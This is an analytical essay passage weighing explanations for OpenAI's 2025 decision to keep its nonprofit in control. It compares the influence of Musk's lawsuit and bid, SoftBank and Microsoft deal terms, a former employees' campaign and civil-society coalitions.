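On 1 May, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) dismissed the claim that the emails formed an express contract. It also dismissed a false-advertising claim and the claims Musk brought on the nonprofit's behalf, and required him to rewrite his racketeering claims to keep them. It allowed him to pursue OpenAI for breach of an implied contract, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. The charitable-trust claim had already survived in March.

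At that stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiff's allegations would support a legal claim if they were true. The ruling therefore didn't make Musk any more likely to be right, but it meant OpenAI could not end his fraud claim early. The company had argued that the claim came too late, because Altman told Musk about a for-profit entity in 2019. Gonzalez Rogers replied that she could not decide this on the record she had. A jury later accepted a similar argument and ended the case, but in May 2025 OpenAI's directors knew only that the company had failed to get the claim dismissed.

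The ruling was probably less decisive than its timing suggests. It came on a Thursday, and OpenAI announced its reversal the following Monday. But the company had been talking to both attorneys general for months and still needed their cooperation. It is more plausible that the directors were already close to deciding to leave the nonprofit in control, and that the ruling removed a reason to wait.

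Altman was the only one of OpenAI's ten directors who was a defendant in the lawsuit. By the time of the trial, Musk wanted the court to remove him from the board, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Altman therefore had more reason than the other directors to want a structure that would look good to a jury, though it is unclear how much this affected the board's decision.

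### A price for the nonprofit's control

On 10 February 2025, six days after the hearing on the injunction, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion (reported in the news as $97.4 billion) for all of the nonprofit's assets. Musk's AI company, xAI, and several investment firms backed the bid. According to OpenAI, Musk had already urged both attorneys general in 2024 to force the nonprofit to auction its assets.

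The board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February. Musk could not bypass the directors, because a charity has no shareholders who could sell to him. But he had put a price on something that OpenAI was planning to give up for an unspecified number of shares.

Musk's offer was higher than anything OpenAI was reported to be considering. Altman had reportedly suggested about half as much (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*). *Not For Private Gain* cites a January 2025 report that put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, less than a third of Musk's offer. Any director who voted for such terms would have had to explain to Jennings and Bonta, and possibly to a judge, why a charity should take so much less than someone had offered in writing.

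OpenAI called the bid a sham and pointed out that the letter contained no evidence of financing and that none of the investors had examined the business. One of them, Ron Baron, had committed $5 million, or about 0.005 percent of the price. OpenAI also alleged that Musk took the bid price from the name of a character in a science fiction novel. Engadget reported that Musk's lawyers told Reuters the bid was serious. But as Nolan pointed out, whether Musk could pay hardly mattered, because a charity's directors don't have to take the best price if a sale would harm its mission.

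These answers justified refusing Musk, but not accepting a low price from others. If the directors turned down $97 billion because control of OpenAI was too important to the mission to sell, they would have found it hard to argue a few months later that the nonprofit should hand control to other investors for $30 billion. The bid thus strengthened the former employees' campaign's argument in April that no price would be enough, though Musk had no interest in making that argument.

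OpenAI avoided most of this problem by letting the nonprofit keep control, so the nonprofit no longer had to sell the asset that was hardest to value. The nonprofit still needed a fair share of the new company. At the $300 billion valuation investors gave OpenAI in spring 2025, matching Musk's $97.4 billion bid would have taken about 32 percent of the shares. The nonprofit received 26 percent, but the company was worth about $500 billion by then.

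The bid made keeping the nonprofit in control more attractive but not necessary, because OpenAI could also have stuck to the December plan and offered the nonprofit more shares.

The bid also hurt Musk's lawsuit. Gonzalez Rogers noted that his offer to buy OpenAI's assets undermined his argument that transferring them would do irreparable harm. In its counterclaims, OpenAI cited an Axios report that he would drop the bid if the company gave up its for-profit plan. If that report was right, he was using the bid to seek the same result as the lawsuit, and OpenAI's directors would have had reason to see the two as one campaign.

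### The special voting rights

The best evidence that Musk influenced the question of control is a Financial Times story about how OpenAI might defend itself against him. According to Reuters' *OpenAI weighs special voting rights to guard against hostile takeovers, FT reports* (2025), the newspaper cited people with direct knowledge of the discussions, who said Altman and the board were considering special voting rights for the nonprofit in the restructured company. Altman and the board had made no firm decision. Not For Private Gain dates the story to 17 February, 59 days before its own first letter to the attorneys general, though Reuters dates it to 18 February.

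Special voting rights let a shareholder control a company without owning most of it. Fortune (2025) compared the idea to Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta, where his shares carry extra votes. Under the December plan, anyone who bought enough shares in OpenAI's business could eventually have controlled it, as in an ordinary company. Special votes could let the nonprofit block a hostile bidder even with a minority of the stock. Nolan reported that such rights could also let it overrule other investors.

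OpenAI's own court filing is evidence that the board took the threat seriously. In the counterclaims, its lawyers wrote that the directors had considered "next steps in the event Musk's attempts to gain control of OpenAI escalated" and had commissioned legal and financial analyses of the bid. OpenAI was claiming that Musk had harmed it by wasting its time, so it had an incentive to make the board's response sound elaborate. Still, the filing is consistent with what the Financial Times had reported two months earlier, and no former employee was involved in either.

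The Class N stock that OpenAI created in October does much of what the February story described. A bidder who bought every share the nonprofit does not own could remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but only the nonprofit could appoint their replacements. The nonprofit can also veto a sale. A lawyer designing a defense against Musk would want both protections.

Musk's bid could explain the nonprofit's votes, as could the former employees' influence, but it does not explain the safety terms. A board worried about hostile bidders had no reason to adopt the mission-only rule, which stops directors from considering profit on safety issues, or to give the nonprofit's safety committee an approval right over the PBC's actions.

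The campaign noticed the overlap too. In its May letter, it cited the Financial Times story to explain how the nonprofit could have a majority of the votes without a majority of the shares, and it called voting control "necessary but not sufficient". By then OpenAI had promised the kind of control it had been considering in February, and the former employees' distinctive requests were those that went beyond it.

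Musk was one possible reason for the voting rights, but Nolan observed that they would also have helped OpenAI answer the criticism that it had moved away from its mission. Several former employees had publicly criticized the company in 2024, so they may have contributed to that general pressure.

### Where the former employees joined the lawsuit

On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked Gonzalez Rogers for permission to file a brief in Musk's case. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who also signed the campaign's letter, filed the request for them. Most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy, according to Goldman (2025) in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*.

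The former employees argued that if the nonprofit agreed to a change that took away its controlling role, "that would fundamentally violate its mission" (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025). One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, accused Altman in a three-page declaration of lying to staff about the agreements that barred departing employees from criticizing the company. He had come to see the OpenAI Charter as "a smoke screen" for attracting idealistic recruits.

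Markov worked at Anthropic by then, so OpenAI's complaint about critics who had joined a rival was accurate in his case. But he also had a financial reason to stay quiet. He told Goldman that a large fraction of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Few of the other former employees are known to have spoken so clearly against their own interests.

The court had already rejected the brief when the board made its decision. In a footnote to the 1 May order, Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept it because it contained "factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues. The objection was routine at that stage, when the court considers only the facts the plaintiff alleges. Twelve people willing to describe what OpenAI's leaders had told them could have been more useful to Musk as trial witnesses, and OpenAI's lawyers would have known that.

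The former employees' brief had a better chance of reaching Bonta. Musk had named him as an involuntary defendant, and Bonta's request to be let out of the case was still pending when they filed it. His lawyers would normally have received an automatic notice of the filing, six days before the campaign wrote to his office. Jennings's office had filed its own brief in the case a few months earlier and had reason to follow it. Neither attorney general is known to have used the former employees' brief. The evidence shows only that Bonta's lawyers probably had access to its argument for nonprofit control 24 days before OpenAI accepted the principle.

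### Would keeping control have helped in court?

Litigation risk can explain the reversal only if the directors expected that leaving the nonprofit in charge would reduce that risk. Gonzalez Rogers had offered an early trial because of the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred". A company still controlled by its charity could argue that no such conversion was taking place, so the directors might well have expected the risk to fall.

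OpenAI did use the structure this way. After the verdict, its lead trial lawyer, Savitt, told reporters that "OpenAI is a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). That would have been harder for him to say if the December plan had gone ahead.

But much of Musk's case concerned the past, including the creation of the for-profit in 2019 and Microsoft's investment in 2023. Keeping the nonprofit in control in 2025 would not undo either. Musk continued the suit and filed a new complaint on 22 May, seventeen days after the announcement. In October OpenAI was still asking the judge to reject four of his claims, including the charitable-trust claim, without a trial (OpenAI, *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). She refused in January 2026 and sent the case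 to a jury (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

The directors' reversal did not end Musk's lawsuit. This is only modest evidence against the litigation explanation, because they may have wanted to strengthen their defense rather than end the case. Musk was a competitor with a long personal grievance, so OpenAI's lawyers can't have expected him to give up easily.

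Bonta's refusal to join the suit is weaker evidence against this explanation than it seems. Musk could not bring the self-dealing claim without Bonta's permission, because California law reserves that claim for the attorney general and a short list of others. But Musk did not need Bonta for the charitable-trust claim, which the judge had let him bring as a donor. Bonta also objected to Musk's interests in the dispute without endorsing OpenAI's plan. His refusal left OpenAI facing two potential opponents separately, which was not obviously safer than facing them together.

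The lawsuit and the bid probably gave the board enough reason to look for a way to keep votes with the nonprofit, and the February story suggests that it was already looking before the campaign wrote. They explain less well why OpenAI gave up the rest of its plan in May, since the company had held out for two months after the March order and the trial was still ten months away. The attorneys general could turn Musk's arguments into an immediate obstacle, and his pressure most likely mattered through them. This explanation doesn't depend on the former employees, so the reversal claim looks weaker. The pressure claim can still be true, because the board could have been responding to Musk, the attorneys general and the former employees.

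### A verdict that came too late to settle the question

Musk and OpenAI both kept appealing to Bonta and Jennings. On 6 April 2026, three weeks before the trial, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, asked them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Kwon wrote that Musk had repeatedly tried and failed to take control of the nonprofit for personal gain. The letter served OpenAI's trial strategy, so it is weak evidence of how worried the directors had been a year earlier, but it does show that OpenAI expected the two offices to remain interested in who controlled the charity.

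By the trial, Musk's case had narrowed to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, Fortune (2026) reported. On 18 May, the jury found that he had sued too late. It answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

The result makes the lawsuit look like less of a threat than it was in 2025. OpenAI argued that Musk had three years to sue over a breach of trust, and that he had known enough to do so by 2019, when the company created its for-profit arm. He replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft invested in 2023. The judge twice declined to settle this dispute herself because it depended on facts that a jury had to weigh. A director estimating the risk in May 2025 would have had to allow for the possibility that a jury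 would believe Musk about the dates, and then for the toss-up over whether a trust existed.

The sums at stake were also large. An hour before the verdict, a damages expert for Musk began telling the judge that $134 billion of OpenAI's value could be traced to Musk's donations. The estimate was partisan, and OpenAI was by then worth far more than a year earlier, but even a small fraction of that sum would have worried its board in 2025.

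Musk's lawyer Molo stressed that the jury had made no finding on the charitable trust. Savitt called the verdict "a substantive one" because, in his view, Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Musk's planned appeal would first have to address the filing deadline, so the courts may never decide whether OpenAI's founders created a trust.

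## Investors' and Microsoft's demands as an explanation

Musk sued to stop the restructuring, whereas OpenAI's investors had made it a condition of their funding. The investors seem an unlikely cause of the May 2025 decision to keep the nonprofit in control, because they were pushing for the opposite. Their deadlines may still have contributed to it by making it expensive for OpenAI to fight two state attorneys general.

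### What investors wanted changed

In its December 2024 plan, OpenAI said that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (Fortune, 2024). Conventional equity meant ordinary shares with no cap on returns, and the "bespokeness" included the nonprofit's control of the business. According to Obsolete, investors had reportedly balked at that control since the board briefly fired Altman in 2023, and OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in May 2025 that the structure had deterred many of them.

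These demands explain why OpenAI wanted to restructure, but not why it left the nonprofit in charge. If investors had been the only people pressing the board, the December plan would probably have gone ahead.

### Two deadlines

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, in a round led by the venture firm Thrive Capital that valued the company at $157 billion. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not changed its structure within two years. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* said that only some investors had this right and that they could also renegotiate. The Peak, citing documents seen by the New York Times, said instead that the investment would turn into debt. Under all three accounts, OpenAI had until about October 2026 to change its structure.

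The second deadline was closer and involved more money. On 31 March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out the terms. OpenAI would get $10 billion in April regardless, and up to $30 billion more in December if it had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances. If it missed the deadline, the second payment would be only $10 billion. A waterfall is the order in which a company pays out money to its owners, and OpenAI's included the profit caps.

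So $20 billion depended on the restructuring. The lower figure of $10 billion, given by Engadget and Obsolete, probably counts only SoftBank's own money, since SoftBank planned to raise a quarter of the total from other investors. Obsolete added the $20 billion to the $6.6 billion from 2024 and wrote that OpenAI might have to "pay back" $26.6 billion. That overstates the danger a little, because SoftBank had not yet paid the $20 billion. OpenAI risked never receiving it, which is bad for a company with large bills but not as bad as having to return money it has spent.

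SoftBank's published condition covers how OpenAI divided its profits but not who controlled the company. SoftBank published only a summary, and the contract may have included more. If the summary is complete, SoftBank, OpenAI's most important new investor, had already agreed five weeks before the May decision to terms that OpenAI could meet with the nonprofit still in control.

### What delay would have cost

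Jennings and Bonta could use these deadlines against OpenAI without winning a lawsuit. They could have sued in the autumn and left the case pending, or kept reviewing the deal into the new year. Few boards would close a transaction of this size while two states were deciding whether to challenge it.

A rough calculation, using SoftBank's real terms but invented probabilities, shows why OpenAI might have conceded. Suppose OpenAI had a 40 percent chance of missing the deadline if it defended the December plan, and a 10 percent chance if it left the nonprofit in control. Keeping the nonprofit in control would then have saved OpenAI an expected $6 billion (0.3 × $20 billion), or 2 percent of the $300 billion at which investors valued the company that spring. The concession would have been worth making if nonprofit control reduced OpenAI's value by less than 2 percent.

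Agreeing to keep the profit caps would have raised OpenAI's chance of losing the $20 billion from 40 percent to nearly 100. SoftBank was paying for new rules for distributing profits, and OpenAI would almost certainly have failed the condition if it had kept the old ones. The deadline therefore made OpenAI less willing to keep the caps, although it made the company more willing to grant another demand from the former employees' campaign.

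OpenAI's directors also gave up very little by leaving the nonprofit in control, because they were the nonprofit's directors. Not For Private Gain pointed out in November that if most of them were loyal to the PBC, the nonprofit's power over appointments would mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. Under the December plan, the directors would eventually have had to answer to those shareholders.

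The deadline may have been less firm than it looks, because SoftBank could have extended it and by the autumn had good reason to. In March, SoftBank had agreed to a price that valued OpenAI at $300 billion including the new money. By October the company was worth about $500 billion, so SoftBank would be paying $20 billion for shares worth about $33 billion. OpenAI could perhaps have sold the same shares to someone else for more, though the higher valuation may have depended on investors expecting the restructuring to succeed. The threat of losing SoftBank's money was probably most serious in the spring, when the board gave up on ending nonprofit control.

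The deadline also put pressure on the officials. Obsolete's reporter doubted that OpenAI needed to restructure to keep raising money, but thought that "aggressive deadlines" had helped the company present restructuring as a matter of survival. No elected official wants to be blamed for ruining a large local employer. According to Obsolete, OpenAI executives told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it did not get its way. On the day the deal closed, Altman wrote that he had told Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. Bonta insisted on a promise to keep the headquarters in California, which suggests that he took the possibility of a move seriously.

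The deadlines probably helped the states more than they helped OpenAI, at least on control, because only OpenAI had to finish by a set date.

The former employees could still have mattered. The deadlines gave Jennings and Bonta leverage, but they could have used all of it to get the nonprofit a larger stake. The April letter argued that they should insist on nonprofit control instead. Jennings's office says she already wanted that, but if either official was undecided, the letter might have had an unexpectedly large effect because it arrived when a delay would have hurt OpenAI most.

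### How SoftBank and Microsoft reacted in May

The calculation above works only if investors did not much mind nonprofit control. SoftBank, at least, seems not to have minded. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said that "nothing has really changed". He also called the new plan "something that we expected", according to NBC DFW, and repeated that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year. Altman told reporters that SoftBank would still invest its full $30 billion and that the revised plan would achieve the same aim as the old one, according to The Edge Singapore.

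Goto was speaking at an earnings press conference, and as finance chief he had good reason to sound calm about SoftBank's largest investment. But his remark fits the terms SoftBank published in March and the February reports that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit. SoftBank presumably knew about those reports when it signed.

Microsoft was harder to satisfy. It had invested $13.75 billion and remained the biggest holdout among investors, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Said to Be Key Holdout for OpenAI Restructuring Plan* (2025). OpenAI needed approval from Microsoft and other early investors, while SoftBank could only withhold money. People who described Microsoft's position to Bloomberg said it wanted to protect the value of its investment. The Star's *Microsoft seen as key to OpenAI restructuring plan* (2025) reported that Microsoft was negotiating over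 its share of the new company and other parts of its contract.

OpenAI could settle those questions about money and technology without ending the nonprofit's control. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) reports that Jennings said she would review the new plan to ensure that the nonprofit "retains appropriate control". OpenAI needed agreement from two states that cared about control and from Microsoft, which cared mostly about its returns. It could offer each of them what it wanted most, and the October terms suggest that it did.

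### Microsoft's terms

Microsoft came out of the recapitalization with about 27 percent of the PBC, worth $135 billion. It had held 32 percent, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but the old stake had a profit cap and the new one does not. OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, according to Sylhet Mirror's *Microsoft, OpenAI restructure partnership, granting more independence* (2025).

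The terms on AGI mattered more for the nonprofit. Under the old contract, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit's board could have kept AGI off the market if it thought that best for humanity. Under the new contract, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including some commercial rights to whatever OpenAI makes after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first. JP Morgan analysts told investors that Microsoft could "now count on 7 years of runway", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

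Nolan (2025) wrote in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions. That seems right, though OpenAI gained the freedom to buy computing power elsewhere, which it badly wanted. Microsoft has since announced another amendment to the agreement, under which it remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner.

### What the end of the profit caps was worth

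Every investor now holds ordinary stock, which has no cap on returns. How much the nonprofit lost when the caps were removed depends on how well OpenAI does, because a cap makes no difference until an investor reaches it.

Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times the original investment "does not really constrain" fundraising. Obsolete's reporter inferred that investors would fight to remove such a cap only if they thought they might reach it. Altman publicly justified removing the caps by saying they "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many AGI companies. This is a weak argument, because if competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, the caps would rarely apply and keeping them would cost investors little.

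Investors may also have had more mundane reasons to object to the caps, since a share with limited returns is hard to price and awkward to sell on a stock exchange. The 100-fold cap applied only to first-round investors, and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps that remained in 2025, so some investors may have been closer to reaching their caps.

OpenAI designed the caps for cases in which it became extremely valuable. Obsolete estimated one such case, using the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about the economic value of AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. The figure is not reliable, but it illustrates what was at stake. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of that value, or under $309 billion, and the nonprofit would have taken most of the rest. With 27 percent of an uncapped company, Microsoft would hold about $8.3 trillion, before allowing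 for any new shares.

### What the nonprofit got in exchange

Besides its 26 percent of the PBC, the nonprofit received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later. According to OpenAI, the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares grows with the price. If the company issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would make it worth about $5 trillion. A person involved in the restructuring told The Information that, at that value, the warrant could bring the nonprofit shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

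The nonprofit's $130 billion stake is worth far more than the sums reported earlier, mostly because OpenAI's valuation rose. In late 2024 the reported plan was to give the nonprofit about $37.5 billion, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. That was 24 percent of a company then worth $157 billion, so the final share was only slightly larger. The $30 billion reported in January 2025 would have been 19 percent at the same valuation and 9 percent at the $340 billion that OpenAI was then seeking. The nonprofit's final share was therefore between 2 and 17 percentage points larger than in these reports, and it also kept its control, which it would have given up under the earlier plan.

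It is hard to say whether this was a fair price. Aguilar and Bracy, two members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, complain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that no independent appraiser confirmed it. OpenAI says the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers, and Jennings had hired Moelis, so the better complaint is that outsiders can't check the advisers' work. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers, and without that number and the details of the old caps, outsiders can't compare what the nonprofit gave up with what it got.

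The warrant rewards the nonprofit if OpenAI grows tenfold in 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution, and that it might influence the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee when it decides on releases. The mission-only rule forbids the committee's members from considering money, but they will still know about the warrant.

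### A public offering and a vote on directors

Ordinary shares also made it possible for OpenAI to go public. Altman said on the day the recapitalization closed that going public was "the most likely path", given how much capital the company would need. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confidentially filed for a public offering in 2026, when it was worth $852 billion.

Investors also gained some power over the board, since they can remove up to a third of the PBC's directors in a year by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain warned that they might use this power against directors they thought cared too much about the mission.

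At the closing, removing a director over the nonprofit's opposition would have been difficult. It would have required the votes of nearly all the other shares, so Microsoft could have blocked it with its 27 percent. Investors gained a way to register strong displeasure with a director but could not choose a board they preferred.

### The requests that would have cost investors most

The outcome is consistent with investors having limited what the attorneys general could obtain. The requests that would have cost investors the most, for profit caps and for the nonprofit's ownership of AGI, both failed. The committee kept its power to halt releases, but investors had already put money into OpenAI while that power existed.

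Not For Private Gain more or less accepted this explanation for AGI. It acknowledged that leaving AGI to the nonprofit could have clashed with OpenAI's plans to go public, so OpenAI would have been conceding a great deal. OpenAI would also have had to refuse Microsoft the rights it was demanding in exchange for its consent.

Charity law could also explain this pattern. The officials may have given up the caps because the law let them, regardless of what investors wanted. An attorney general may treat the caps as a financial asset, which a charity can exchange for something of equal value, and California Attorney General Bonta's memorandum does rely on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit. Nobody can compensate the public in the same way for an unsafe release.

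The pattern also matches the campaign's own priorities. Its May letter had set aside the caps and the ownership of AGI to concentrate on the duty to the mission. An official who used that letter to set priorities would have ended up with much the same list. Investors' resistance more likely decided the question, since they had $20 billion and a veto and the campaign had neither, but the refusals alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

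Potential losses to investors also don't explain every refusal. The campaign had asked for the removal of directors who had undermined the board's decision, and for a board with relevant expertise. Investors would have lost little from either change, but OpenAI's leaders, who were doing the negotiating, would have found both unwelcome.

### Whether the mission-only rule limits investors too

The mission-only rule is the main exception to the pattern, because it binds the directors of the company that investors own. Delaying a major model could cost shareholders billions of dollars in revenue, and they would have no grounds to complain that the directors didn't weigh that loss.

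Aguilar and Bracy argue that prospective shareholders should find the arrangement alarming. The nonprofit's control comes from its Class N stock rather than its 26 percent stake, so it could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. Aguilar and Bracy were urging the federal securities regulator to demand fuller disclosure before the public offering, so they had reason to stress the danger. But according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*, OpenAI itself has listed its unusual structure among the risks to investors in a document, although a spokesperson called it a standard legal disclosure.

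The rule was better for investors than the terms on which they had invested. The old operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit in every decision, while the rule covered only safety and security. But the December plan would have been better still for them, because directors would have balanced profit against the mission on everything.

Investors do not seem to have considered the rule on safety and security a large burden. SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, two months after the rule took effect, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), but this is weak evidence because it had already committed the money. Its agreement in February 2026 to invest another $30 billion, announced in SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), is better evidence because by then it knew the rule and could have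 declined. Investors may expect OpenAI to read "safety and security" narrowly, or they may think a serious accident would hurt their returns anyway.

Still, no investor is known to have asked for the rule, and the December plan did not include it. Investors' tolerance explains why OpenAI could accept the rule, but the demand must have come from someone else, most likely the attorneys general. The former employees' campaign is one of the places they could have got the idea.

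## Civil-society coalitions and earlier charity disputes

Other campaigners had been pressing Bonta about OpenAI for fifteen months when the former employees' campaign sent its first letter, and one coalition later met him in person. These groups mostly wanted OpenAI to pay the full value of its charitable assets to organizations it did not control, as California's health insurers had done in the 1990s. If the October terms resemble these groups' requests, or what attorneys general usually demand, there is less reason to attribute the terms to the former employees.

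### Public Citizen's letters

The consumer group Public Citizen first wrote to Bonta on 9 January 2024, seven weeks after OpenAI's board fired and reinstated Altman. In *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status*, the group's president, Robert Weissman, argued that the for-profit now controlled the nonprofit, when the law required the reverse. Investors and staff had overturned the directors' decision to fire Altman, and most of the directors who made it had left the board. Weissman asked Bonta to investigate and, if the facts supported his argument, to dissolve the nonprofit. Investors would then pay for the nonprofit's assets, and the money would endow foundations working on AI ethics and safety.

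Public Citizen wrote to Bonta again in March, June and September 2024, and to both attorneys general on 17 December, according to a list in one of its later letters. By Bonta's own account, his investigation began around April 2024, after the first two letters. His deputy sent OpenAI questions in December, after the first four. Public Citizen could therefore have prompted the California inquiry, unlike the former employees' campaign. It is less likely to have prompted Delaware's review, which Jennings opened ten weeks before the group first wrote to her.

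In Public Citizen's *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, sent in September 2024, Weissman wrote that control is normally worth 20 to 30 percent of a company's value. Investors were then valuing OpenAI at $150 billion, so 20 percent was $30 billion. He thought the nonprofit's control was worth more than that, because the new owners could run the company for profit and the nonprofit would lose its claim to profits above the caps.

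He also wanted OpenAI to fund an independent board of experts that would define AGI, hear from the company twice a year and report to Bonta. If the experts found that OpenAI had built AGI, the company might have to give the technology to the State of California, or at least license it free to the state and federal governments. The attorneys general required nothing so ambitious, but Bonta's memorandum gives his office regular meetings with OpenAI. Public Citizen had proposed regular reporting more than six months before the campaign asked for outside supervision of OpenAI's board.

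Former employees are also mentioned in these letters, though they did not write them. Public Citizen's *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation* cited the departure of OpenAI's safety leaders as new evidence that the company had changed. In December 2024, Public Citizen's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise* quoted Jan Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". So former employees' dissent reached both attorneys general four months before the campaign's first letter. This slightly supports the pressure claim, although Leike had posted his complaint publicly and the officials could have read it themselves.

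The December letter also included a complaint that only one of OpenAI's directors had expertise in AI ethics and safety, so the campaign's April request for relevant expertise on the board was not entirely new.

### The EyesOnOpenAI petition

The coalition that became EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta on 29 January 2025. Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation and Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, an advocacy group, led the 27 signatories, most of whom ran California foundations or nonprofits. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), they asked him to investigate, to sue to stop the restructuring and to meet them. But they said OpenAI could restructure once it had an independent valuation and had put the charitable assets under people with no stake in its profits.

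On 9 April, more than fifty organizations, including large foundations and unions such as the California Teamsters, followed this with a 29-page petition. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described it as a formal step that would require Bonta to respond.

San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) sets out what the coalition wanted from a lawsuit:

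- A court would stop the restructuring until OpenAI had dealt with every concern about its charitable assets.
- OpenAI would account for everything the nonprofit had received, spent and developed.
- The valuation would include the nonprofit's right to control the business, and would come to at least $97.4 billion, the amount Musk had bid.
- All of the charitable assets would go to charities fully independent of OpenAI, with strong boards and a suitable track record.

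The coalition had better access to Bonta than the former employees are known to have had. It met him in May 2025 and sent another letter in June, according to Nonprofit Quarterly, which doesn't say whether the meeting came before or after OpenAI's announcement on 5 May. By then the coalition had changed its requests and was asking for a separate nonprofit to receive the assets unrelated to OpenAI's commercial operations, with a board that could monitor those operations and enforce oversight. That brought it closer to the former employees, who wanted a charity to supervise the company, though the coalition wanted a new charity to do it.

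In *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a press release from its member Economic Security Project, EyesOnOpenAI calls itself "one of the driving forces" that pushed Bonta to investigate and led OpenAI to reverse its plan. The claim about the investigation fits poorly with the dates, because Bonta's office had questioned OpenAI 54 days before the coalition's first letter, in which the signatories thanked him for his "current investigation". Some members may have approached him earlier, since CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported in October 2025 that the coalition had been making its case for more than a year.

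The claim about the reversal is more plausible, but it is as hard to prove as the former employees' version because the petition came only eight days before the April letter.

### Which requests the outcome resembles

| Issue | Public Citizen | EyesOnOpenAI petition | Former employees' campaign | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Investors could buy it | OpenAI must pay for any loss of nonprofit control | The nonprofit keeps it | The nonprofit keeps it |
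| Price | At least $30 billion, later about $100 billion | At least $97.4 billion | No price is enough for control | A stake worth about $130 billion |
| Who holds the assets | New, independent charities | Independent charities | The existing nonprofit | The existing nonprofit |
| The nonprofit's board | Dissolve the nonprofit | Move the assets out of its reach | Remove some directors and add expertise | Nearly all directors also sit on the PBC's board |
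| Duty to the mission | No specific wording | No specific wording | Mission first in every decision | Mission only, on safety and security |

The outcome on control and legal duties is closer to what the former employees' campaign wanted. The attorneys general rejected the other two groups' central demand, which was to take the assets away from OpenAI's own nonprofit.

The nonprofit's stake is worth more than the minimum set by either Public Citizen or the coalition, mostly because OpenAI's value rose. As a share of the company, it is above Public Citizen's original 20 percent but below the coalition's minimum. The nonprofit also kept control, which both groups had expected it to sell, but it gave up the profit caps. In September 2025, Public Citizen proposed a minimum payment for giving up the caps, equal to the difference between OpenAI's $500 billion valuation and its estimated value with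 the caps still in place. By that standard, a $100 billion payment would be too small if the capped company was worth less than $400 billion. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the capped value.

The coalition had also identified the main problem with a PBC before the former employees' campaign did. In its January letter, 78 days before the April letter, it called the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit "difficult, bordering on impossible, to enforce" and pointed out that only shareholders could try. The coalition concluded that the assets had to leave OpenAI, whereas the campaign wanted to rewrite the duty, which the officials also chose to do.

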